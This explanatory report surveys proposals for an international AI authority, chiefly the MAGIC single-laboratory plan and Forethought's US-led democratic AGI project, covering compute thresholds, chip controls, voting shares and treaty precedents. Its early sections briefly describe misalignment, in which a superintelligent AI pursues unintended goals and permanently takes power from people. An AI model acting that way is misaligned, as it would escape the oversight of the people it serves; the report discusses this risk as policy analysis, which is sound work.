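# AI safety plans that rely on an international authority

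## What these plans propose and how to read them

An international authority over artificial intelligence (AI) is a body that several states create and give power over AI development. None exists yet, but researchers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed versions since at least 2017, mostly because they fear that developers will build systems far more capable than people and lose control of them. In some versions the body builds the most powerful AI itself. In others it stops everyone from building it, or decides who may use the computing power needed to build it. Governments are at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to "begin discussions" on a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted them to finish it within a year and include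 independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### The danger and the exit

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far better than people at all cognitive work. Both terms are imprecise. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, point out that AGI has no agreed definition and that some people use it for what others call superintelligence. This makes it hard to specify what a ban covers, which is one reason most of the plans set their limits in units of computing power.

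The central fear is misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual account of why this could happen. A modern AI's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated process. Nobody can yet read an AI's goals out of those numbers or write chosen goals into them. Misalignment is most dangerous in a superintelligence, which could take power from people permanently. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect AGI to come before ASI. They want development to stop before even AGI, because AI able to do AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Experts disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey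 cited in the paper, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

The exit is the point at which the danger from building very powerful AI has been durably removed. Developers might reach it by learning to build such AI safely, states might reach it through a lasting ban, or both together might reach it through slow, controlled progress. A one-year pause is not an exit, although it may give people time to find one.

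A leading company could try to reach the exit alone by using its lead for safety work, and a government could order all the companies on its territory to do the same. Scher and colleagues think the lead is too short, because they think making superintelligence safe could take decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Someone who accepts these estimates but believes that six months of concentrated work would be enough would see far less need for an international body.

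Leaving AI development to many competing developers has a different weakness, because each may prefer that everyone slow down but loses ground by slowing down first. Hausenloy and colleagues add that safer designs may be less capable and harder to sell, so competition rewards unsafe ones. Joint control would remove this competition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals made since 2023, gives two more reasons for preferring international rules to national ones: the supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, so checking compliance requires cooperation between countries, and the harm would cross borders too.

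These are good reasons for an agreement among the states able to build advanced AI, but weaker reasons for a single body that includes every state. Scher and colleagues rely on a coalition led by the United States and China to attract the remaining states or suppress their projects. The proposers also admit that centralisation has drawbacks. Hausenloy and colleagues say that several independent research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one laboratory. Scher and colleagues say that their halt would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course does.

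### Why chips are the point of control

To train an AI model, a developer runs specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's weights to fit large amounts of data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. The compute used in a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP refers to the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second.

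The lower a plan sets its limit on training compute, the smaller the installations that inspectors have to find. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip whose capacity serves as a common unit for counting chips (the H100-equivalent), can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If it achieves half of that in practice, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 23,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish that run in a little over three weeks. Ten chips could finish a run of 10²² FLOP in the same time.

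A threshold is an amount of compute above which a plan requires reporting or a licence, or imposes a ban. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to mark general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ among them. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above three of those four thresholds.

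The case for controlling compute rests partly on the fact that models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. Compute is also easier to control than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and hide, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Hausenloy and colleagues add that methods and data may change but every AI system will need computation, and that cloud companies already track the size of training runs for their own purposes.

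The regularity describes past models and may not hold for future ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger systems every year. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time, but they accept that policing models through compute may stop working if advanced models become small and cheap enough. Control through chips is therefore likely to work best early, and a plan that relies on it has limited time. Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would add later refinement and the compute a model uses to answer questions.

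### Three jobs for an authority

The plans differ most in who may build AI systems above the threshold: only the authority, nobody, or those with permission.

Under some plans, a sole developer builds advanced AI in its own laboratory while member states forbid anyone else to do so. Hausenloy and colleagues would give this monopoly to MAGIC, a highly secure research facility under an international treaty. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a joint project that democracies would lead.

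In some plans, the authority would enforce a binding halt to AI development above a stated limit. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, proposes starting with a twenty-year ban, followed by new institutions. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

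An authority that licenses computing power would let AI development continue on conditions. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would require a licence for large amounts of computing power. A related idea is for an international organisation to hold the computing power itself. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee audits above a threshold and could order a pause. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. Under it, a joint international laboratory would take over development of models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and members would prohibit anything above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed.

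As that last proposal shows, one plan can give the authority more than one job. A sole developer also needs most of the powers required to enforce a halt, because its monopoly depends on everyone else stopping. An enforcer that permits smaller training runs under supervision also acts as a licensor for those runs. The plans are not all independent of one another. Miotti is an author of both the MAGIC paper and *A Narrow Path*, so a point on which they agree should not be counted twice.

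### From "CERN for AI" to "IAEA for AI"

Early slogans for these plans borrowed the names of two organisations. One is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to pool their money and researchers. In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dates his first call for a "CERN for AI" to 2017. Chatham House, the British think tank, later described an AI research coalition on this model as an increasingly prominent proposal among academics and policymakers.

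The other model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and watches for breaches of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), company founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain level of capability or compute. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of this regime voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make it law.

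The same short text contains early forms of the other jobs. Altman and his co-authors suggested that major governments might set up a joint project that absorbs many existing efforts, or that everyone might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. However, they rejected a full stop, arguing that it would take something like a global surveillance regime and that even this might not work. Any plan for a halt needs an answer to this objection. OpenAI had an interest in the matter because it was building the technology, but that does not make the objection wrong.

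In June 2023, Guterres called the idea of an IAEA for AI "very interesting" but said only member states could create such a body, according to Inquirer's *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, also supported the idea. Within weeks, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that nuclear technology and AI are too different for the comparison to hold. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) forecasts several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

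Despite these doubts, Altman repeated the IAEA comparison in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he also warned against leaving AI in the hands of one company or country, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for international oversight at the same summit, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 forum post. The post argues that "an IAEA for AI" and "a CERN for AI" are slogans for very different policies. It says the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI is one more laboratory trying to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little for safety. A version that would help would involve a pause and a merger of the leading companies into one project, which the post considers unrealistic. It therefore recommends that states agree on binding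 prohibitions now and create an inspectorate next. This argument depends on the post's explicit premise that AI safety is short of enforcement and political will more than of research. Anyone who thinks the main obstacle is still scientific has more reason to want the laboratory.

### Four questions for every plan

A slogan can win support without specifying what a government would be joining. Four questions help compare the plans: what the international body may do, by when, who enforces its decisions, and who backs it.

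The body's legal powers may include building AI, forbidding or licensing training runs, demanding information and entering data centres. Most of these powers depend on verification, the methods states use to check that others are keeping an agreement, such as inspections, chip registers and intelligence. A strong form is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site suspected of a breach.

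Timing covers when the authority must start work, how long its restrictions last and what would end them. Starting late would make the restrictions harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that AI that speeds up AI research and the wider spread of chips would each make monitoring harder. Both could also make a breakout easier, in which a state or company rushes to build forbidden AI before others can stop it.

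The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards, but national governments turn them into law, and its inspectors cannot close a plant by force. An AI authority that discovers a secret data centre would likewise need someone able and willing to shut it down.

A backer is a state or group of states that gives the authority its money, territory, intelligence and force. One powerful backer may not be enough. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it. For AI, the most likely backers are the United States and China, where most of the developers the authority would have to restrain are based.

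Some plans leave some of these questions open, and how to interpret a gap depends on the kind of text. Scher and colleagues wrote treaty articles with commentary, so readers can judge the exact wording, but they call it an "example agreement" and say that the political will for it does not yet exist. Hausenloy and colleagues offer MAGIC as "one possible scenario" and say they do not address its political feasibility or the laws that would enforce its ban.

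## A single multinational laboratory: the MAGIC proposal

In October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a laboratory created by treaty that would hold a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue for so drastic a step partly because they think it is too late to test a model after its developer has built it. A system may improve rapidly during training, before the auditors that some proposals at the time relied on would examine it. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*, published in July 2023 by Conjecture, the AI company where Miotti worked, adds that once a developer has a fully trained model, someone can steal it, leak it or use it internally, even if a regulator forbids its release. Someone therefore has to watch the training and be able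 to stop it. Hausenloy and colleagues believe that only a central facility allows such close oversight, and only if nobody else can train similar models unwatched.

### Four features that depend on one another

Under the proposal, MAGIC would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. It alone could train models above a compute limit, and it would put safe design ahead of speed. It would guard its work as closely as a nuclear weapons programme does, and all its member states would share the benefits.

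The other features depend heavily on exclusivity. Safer designs take longer to build or are less capable, which the proposal calls a "safety tax", and a laboratory with competitors cannot accept that disadvantage for long. If one large state stayed outside and kept training, MAGIC would fall behind, because its rule is to stop whenever it cannot prove a model safe. Its members would then have to choose between the rule and their lead. Exclusivity in turn depends on security, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a forbidden training run without performing one. It also depends on wide membership, which extends the ban to more territory but brings more governments close to the secrets.

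Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, as existing examples of exclusive control over a technology. Those laboratories are exclusive mainly because their machines cost too much for anyone to duplicate. By 2023, several companies had already paid for their own frontier AI training, so MAGIC could not rely on cost to keep it exclusive and would need a legal ban on such training elsewhere.

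### The ban, step by step

The MAGIC proposal suggests banning any training run outside MAGIC that exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP. A footnote adds a two-threshold scheme from the Conjecture paper. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", national authorities would monitor training runs, require reports and carry out audits. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", they would prohibit runs by default. Conjecture would relax the prohibition if there were good evidence that people could predict and control the resulting systems.

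A follow-up paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), gives MAGIC a larger part in this scheme. A company working between the two thresholds would have to convince a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low, and MAGIC would set and revise the upper limit. Neither paper gives a number for the lower threshold, so it is unclear how many companies would need approval.

Each member state would then order the cloud companies on its territory to refuse runs above the limit. Almost all AI developers rent computing power from such companies, which already record the size of runs, so Hausenloy and colleagues conclude that governments would need no new domestic monitoring system. The concentration of hardware gives this conclusion some support. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71%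 of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, some of these companies also train advanced models, so they would have to enforce the limit on themselves. Monitoring only the leading developers would not be enough either, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced ones together used less than half of the world's AI compute at that time.

States would also check one another's enforcement. The MAGIC proposal covers this in one sentence, with a footnote comparing it to proposals for an "IAEA for AI" that might require physical access to data centres. It does not say who would inspect, how much notice they would give, or how members would settle a disputed finding. The only penalty it names for a member that breaks the rules is the loss of chip supplies.

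That penalty is part of the last step, controlling the hardware. Members would keep a directory of AI chips and withhold the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them from states that stay out or fail to comply. The proposal cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. Far more could reach 10²⁴ FLOP today. Smugglers also evade existing American export controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Even at $50,000 each, that is 60,000 chips, enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs at the limit.

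Miotti adds a "kill switch" for cases where the rules fail. Officials would monitor developers, raise an alarm if the danger passed a set level, and order the developer or its cloud provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model. Governments would rehearse this every few months, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

### How far training has passed the limit

The suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was below the frontier from the start. Miotti describes it as "around the size of ChatGPT", but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times the limit, to train GPT-4, released seven months before the MAGIC paper. The ban would therefore have stopped companies from training successors to products they were already selling. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say what should happen to existing models above the limit.

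The gap has since grown. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least ten times the limit. It estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 460 times the limit. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Many of these figures are rough because companies keep the details secret, but even an error of a factor of two or three would leave these models above the limit. A government that adopted the 2023 number now would be ordering companies to go back several years in training scale, which is much harder to ask of them and their investors than a freeze.

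The MAGIC proposal admits that compute may stop being a good guide to capability, and this weakness has also begun to show. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it had shifted effort to post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

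MAGIC's limit is a hundred times lower than McCandlish's figure, so it would probably still have caught most of these models. But in *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because computing clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to build dangerous systems. If so, MAGIC would have to keep lowering its limit, which would bring ever smaller installations under the ban and weaken the proposal's assurance that most AI development could carry on as before.

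*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends compute as the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk. MAGIC's lower threshold is such a filter. At the upper threshold, the final decision relies on the same imperfect measure, although MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* later chose the same upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and defended it as deliberately cautious.

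AI companies have begun to discuss another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures and supported work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks of its own as a basis for limits. Loss would also be harder for MAGIC's inspectors to check. They can estimate compute from how many chips ran and for how long, but they would need access to the model to measure its loss.

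### What the laboratory would do

MAGIC's researchers would begin with the largest existing models, such as GPT-4 in 2023. They would redesign these models, rather than train larger ones, until people could understand how the models worked and know the limits of what they could do. Their first goal would be a provably safe model that matched existing capabilities. After that they would increase capability slowly, and if a proof failed, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

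The MAGIC proposal mentions two candidate designs for safer AI. "Cognitive Emulations" would imitate human reasoning so that their limits would be predictable, and the "Open Agency" model would separate an AI's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. The proposal acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for safer architectures so far, and that neither design could compete with an ordinary model given more compute.

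This sequence depends on what counts as proof, which the proposal does not define. Miotti later gave examples of evidence that a developer might present, such as that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, or that getting round the safeguards would cost more than $100,000. He also wrote that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe in this way. If that remains true, MAGIC would stay at its starting capability indefinitely. People who expect the alternative to cause human extinction may accept that, but member states would still be waiting for the benefits that persuaded them to join.

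The plan for sharing benefits partly allows for this delay. MAGIC would start with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its discoveries would cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them once MAGIC had checked that they were safe to release. It would turn only later to general systems able to automate a large part of the economy, and members would share the profits from these equitably. The proposal includes no formula for the shares. The early benefits look like a weak reason to join, because narrow AI would stay legal outside MAGIC and a private company built AlphaFold without any treaty.

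Safety research could be dangerous to share. If MAGIC learned to get the same capability from a smaller model, anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models would get a much more capable system. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

### Secrecy against open membership

For security, MAGIC would keep sensitive systems off the internet, divide its scientists into compartments, and subject them to background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". Staff who revealed secrets could go to prison, and those who left would be barred from similar projects. The authors cite as evidence that this is possible the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and which the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946. This is a poor precedent because the project was hidden from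 the public but not from the Soviet Union, whose spies included the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The project also operated under American wartime law, whereas the authors do not say which country's courts would try a MAGIC scientist.

The MAGIC proposal calls for a neutral and stable host and suggests Singapore because of its technological expertise, technocratic government and good relations with both the United States and China. Those relations might make the site acceptable to both powers, but if either decided to seize the models, neither good relations nor Singapore alone could protect the site.

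Secrecy conflicts with the promise that every state may join. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of involving more actors. The MAGIC proposal would let all states take part in the ban but only selected experts in the advanced research. Selection would depend on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and a fair spread of nationalities. The proposal predicts that states without access to the research would join anyway, for the economic benefits and the greater safety. Such a state would give up its own advanced AI in exchange for a share of discoveries it could not check.

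Because central control could slow safety research, the paper suggests as a fallback a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Researchers would not all have to move to one place, but there would be more sites to guard, and the paper acknowledges that control would be harder. Laboratories in different countries might even start to compete, and the paper proposes no rule against this.

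### From national bans to a treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, would each impose a national ban. These bans would become the basis for a treaty creating MAGIC. Miotti, in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, named the United States and Britain to start the process. In *Taking control* he added a timetable in which governments would see a draft treaty six months after the British summit of November 2023 and most major AI powers would sign within twelve. No such treaty followed, and three years later the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to begin discussions.

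An American ban alone would reach most of the world's AI hardware. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But the United States would have to move first even though it has the most to lose, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months. Miotti proposes to bring in reluctant states through sanctions, export controls and access to MAGIC's expertise. China was already under American chip controls in 2023, so a threat to impose them would have added little.

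The MAGIC proposal also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry could switch to substitutes for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would ask states to give up advanced AI before anyone had a safe version to replace it.

MAGIC's design cannot be separated from what states would agree to, even if a paper that describes a goal can reasonably leave the politics to others. Miotti cites polls in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 78% of British respondents supported a "global watchdog", but those polls did not ask people to accept the drawbacks of a ban. The proposal sets out no budget, voting rules or governing body, so a government could not tell what it would pay or whether others could outvote it. It also leaves out legislation, so the ban is undefined. A developer might split its training into several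 smaller runs or keep refining an old model, and a law would have to specify whether those runs count together.

Relying on a ban weakens, most of all, the argument for the laboratory itself. If states could agree on the ban and enforce it, they would already have removed the immediate danger and could decide later whether to build MAGIC. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote the following year, takes the steps in that order.

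## A joint project led by democracies: Forethought's proposal

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes that nine democracies found a joint project to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, with the United States holding just over half the votes. He starts from what the United States might accept, whereas MAGIC depends on a ban that nearly every state would have to accept. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that built the first global satellite communications system in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), giving other countries a say in relatively few decisions, and leaving the rest to the United States, would secure most of the benefits of an international project.

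MacAskill counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AI had met this standard.

### Members, shares and votes

The founders would be the members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later, although Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. He concedes that the list is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

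The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that keep to the project's limits on AI training, whether or not they join. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Only countries could vote, in proportion to their equity.

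Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These major decisions include which company builds the AI, what rules the AI must follow, when to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights.

The allies' influence depends mainly on the requirement for six founders, because the United States could sometimes pass the two-thirds test alone. Before the project sold any of the last 23% of the equity, the United States would own 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated, or 67.5%. Its share of the votes would be about as high if companies, which cannot vote, bought nearly all of the 23%. If voters held all of the equity, the United States would need almost all of its partners or some outside investors, since the founders together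 hold 67%, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's plan leaves out the requirement for six founders, so under that text the allies might have no guaranteed say in anything.

Even with the requirement restored, the United States could veto any major decision, because everyone else together would hold at most 48% of the equity. The draft treaty counts enforcing the agreement as a major decision, so the United States could also veto a penalty against itself.

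Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. He wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10%, the United States would pay 52/90 of the cost of a trillion-dollar run, or about $580 billion. He admits that governments might find even $1 trillion politically difficult.

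### What companies could still build

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and own the models they made, whereas MAGIC would employ its own scientists. MacAskill hopes that very large training runs would attract the companies. Others could buy equity and share the profits.

In the plan's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. But the draft treaty would let members train models above 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could check that the models were not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research and development.

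Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* defends the looser version. Once AI can do AI research without people, it could improve so quickly that nobody has time to learn to control it, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive. The project would therefore have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at developing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build advanced AI for other purposes. Governments would subsidise AI that helps people forecast events, analyse policy or negotiate agreements, so that decision-makers could better handle what came next.

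To enforce this, the project could test models at intervals during training and place its own supervisors inside companies. Offenders could lose the right to train models or go to prison. Forethought accepts that nobody can define the forbidden abilities precisely, but points out that the law against financial fraud works without a complete definition of fraud. A reader replied that a clear line would be hard to draw here. Much of the skill needed for AI research is programming skill, which AI companies already sell, so disputes would arise over ordinary products as well as rare cases.

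The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times MAGIC's limit and about twice the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take nearly eight months to reach it. Few developers could manage that, which makes close supervision practical. But by McCandlish's figure, the rule would not apply to most of Anthropic's 2026 models, however capable they were. If AI that can automate research needs no more compute than those models did, the project would have no monopoly on such AI until it lowered the limit, as the draft treaty allows.

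### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the history the design relies on. In 1961 the United States committed to a global satellite system, largely to win prestige and influence in its contest with the Soviet Union. It had the technology to build one alone, but Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries. In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia.

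Those agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, based on expected use of the system, and ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, which required at least some European support. For some of them, including budgets and launches, this fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

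Forethought takes this history as evidence that a leading state may choose to share control of a strategically important technology if it keeps most of that control. The history also suggests that a small group can negotiate quickly, particularly if it postpones the hardest disputes. The permanent agreements that replaced the interim ones in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT.

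The AGI treaty would also be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The precedent only weakly supports this part of the plan. In the 1960s all the parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could safely wait for a better bargain. AGI might instead widen the American lead. Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to promise influence later in return for control now. The allies would also find it harder to make the United States keep such a promise.

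Intelsat could succeed without stopping competitors. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, and it harmed nobody. But a rival AGI project could be dangerous even if it started late and had fewer members.

The paper lists other differences. AGI would have much more military value than communications satellites, so the United States might share less. Private companies own almost all the chips, whereas governments controlled the rockets. But the United States relies more on foreign suppliers than it did in the 1960s, especially the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes equipment for chip factories. This should help its partners bargain, although the plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group.

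### Why several governments, and why democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. The project's board would decide what goals and rules to give the AGI. If the AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the project could gain enough power to disarm every other state or prevent any of them from catching up. Forethought does not consider this certain, because it depends on how fast and for how long AI improves, and on how much the project needs outsiders. But Forethought thinks it is likely enough that people should choose the board as if they were choosing a government.

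*AGI and World Government* favours a project led by several governments over one led by a company or a single government. A company's board has never governed a country, and its chief executive might come to ignore it. A single government might turn authoritarian, whereas several could oppose one another. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum version of the paper, illustrates this with a simple calculation. Suppose any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If a takeover needs the cooperation of *n* leaders, the chance that all of them want it is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

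The calculation treats the leaders' characters as independent, although authoritarian politics often spreads between countries. A bigger problem is that *n* is the number of leaders a takeover would need, not the number of members in the project. With 52% of the votes and half the data centres, an American president might need no other leader, so *n* could be one. The formula therefore supports strong safeguards against the largest member more than it supports having many members.

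The argument for leaving out authoritarian states is more contentious. Forethought reasons that going from one ruler to a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive multiplies it by only about ten. The paper also cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The argument about numbers assumes that people in rich, allied countries already hold most of the moral views worth including, which people elsewhere have reason to doubt. Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly.

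### Three alternatives

MacAskill compares his project with an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the UN.

He thinks a joint project would be more legitimate than an American one, would share benefits more widely and would make dictatorship less likely. Pooled resources could also lengthen the project's lead over competitors and give it time to pause. But decisions would be slower, which could let competitors catch up or lead to fatal mistakes, and more people would be able to leak secrets. How much safer a joint project would be depends on whether the partners could really restrain the United States.

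A joint project would be more likely than private companies to gain a monopoly, which would reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. Government involvement could also improve security. MacAskill weighs these benefits against the loss of innovation and the concentration of power.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by two of his colleagues, had already considered a similar choice and tentatively reached the opposite conclusion. It argues that competing companies have a commercial reason to sell their best AI to the public and to expose one another's misconduct. Only rules would make a single project do these things, and it could abandon the rules once it was powerful enough. The paper also argues that centralising would probably not reduce racing much, since regulation could restrain the companies and competition sometimes rewards safety.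 A single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also attract more determined attempts at theft.

A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. MacAskill thinks it would be less feasible, because it would require more concessions to authoritarian states and could stall in the Security Council. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, gives an example that supports the point about feasibility: the International Seabed Authority failed to get the United States to join without weighted voting. But the review also covers ITER, the fusion reactor project, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and India. ITER weights its votes and requires unanimity on many issues. Rival powers can evidently run a joint research project, at least when the technology offers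 neither side a quick military advantage.

### The race with those outside

Leaving China out makes the project easier to found, but the project then has to stay ahead of China or persuade it to stop. MacAskill thinks pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable. Pauses of that length would fit within the United States' lead, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about six months, provided nobody steals the models. The project's enormous training runs are meant to extend the lead. They would also bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts because AI systems could then do much of the safety work during the pauses.

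Forethought warns that centralising Western development could prompt China to centralise too, in which case the West's lead might stay the same or shrink. China might also try harder to steal model weights or slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing at the crucial time could also be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China.

To reassure countries outside the project, the plan would offer those in good standing access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit on training or attacked members would be shut out of AI-related trade.

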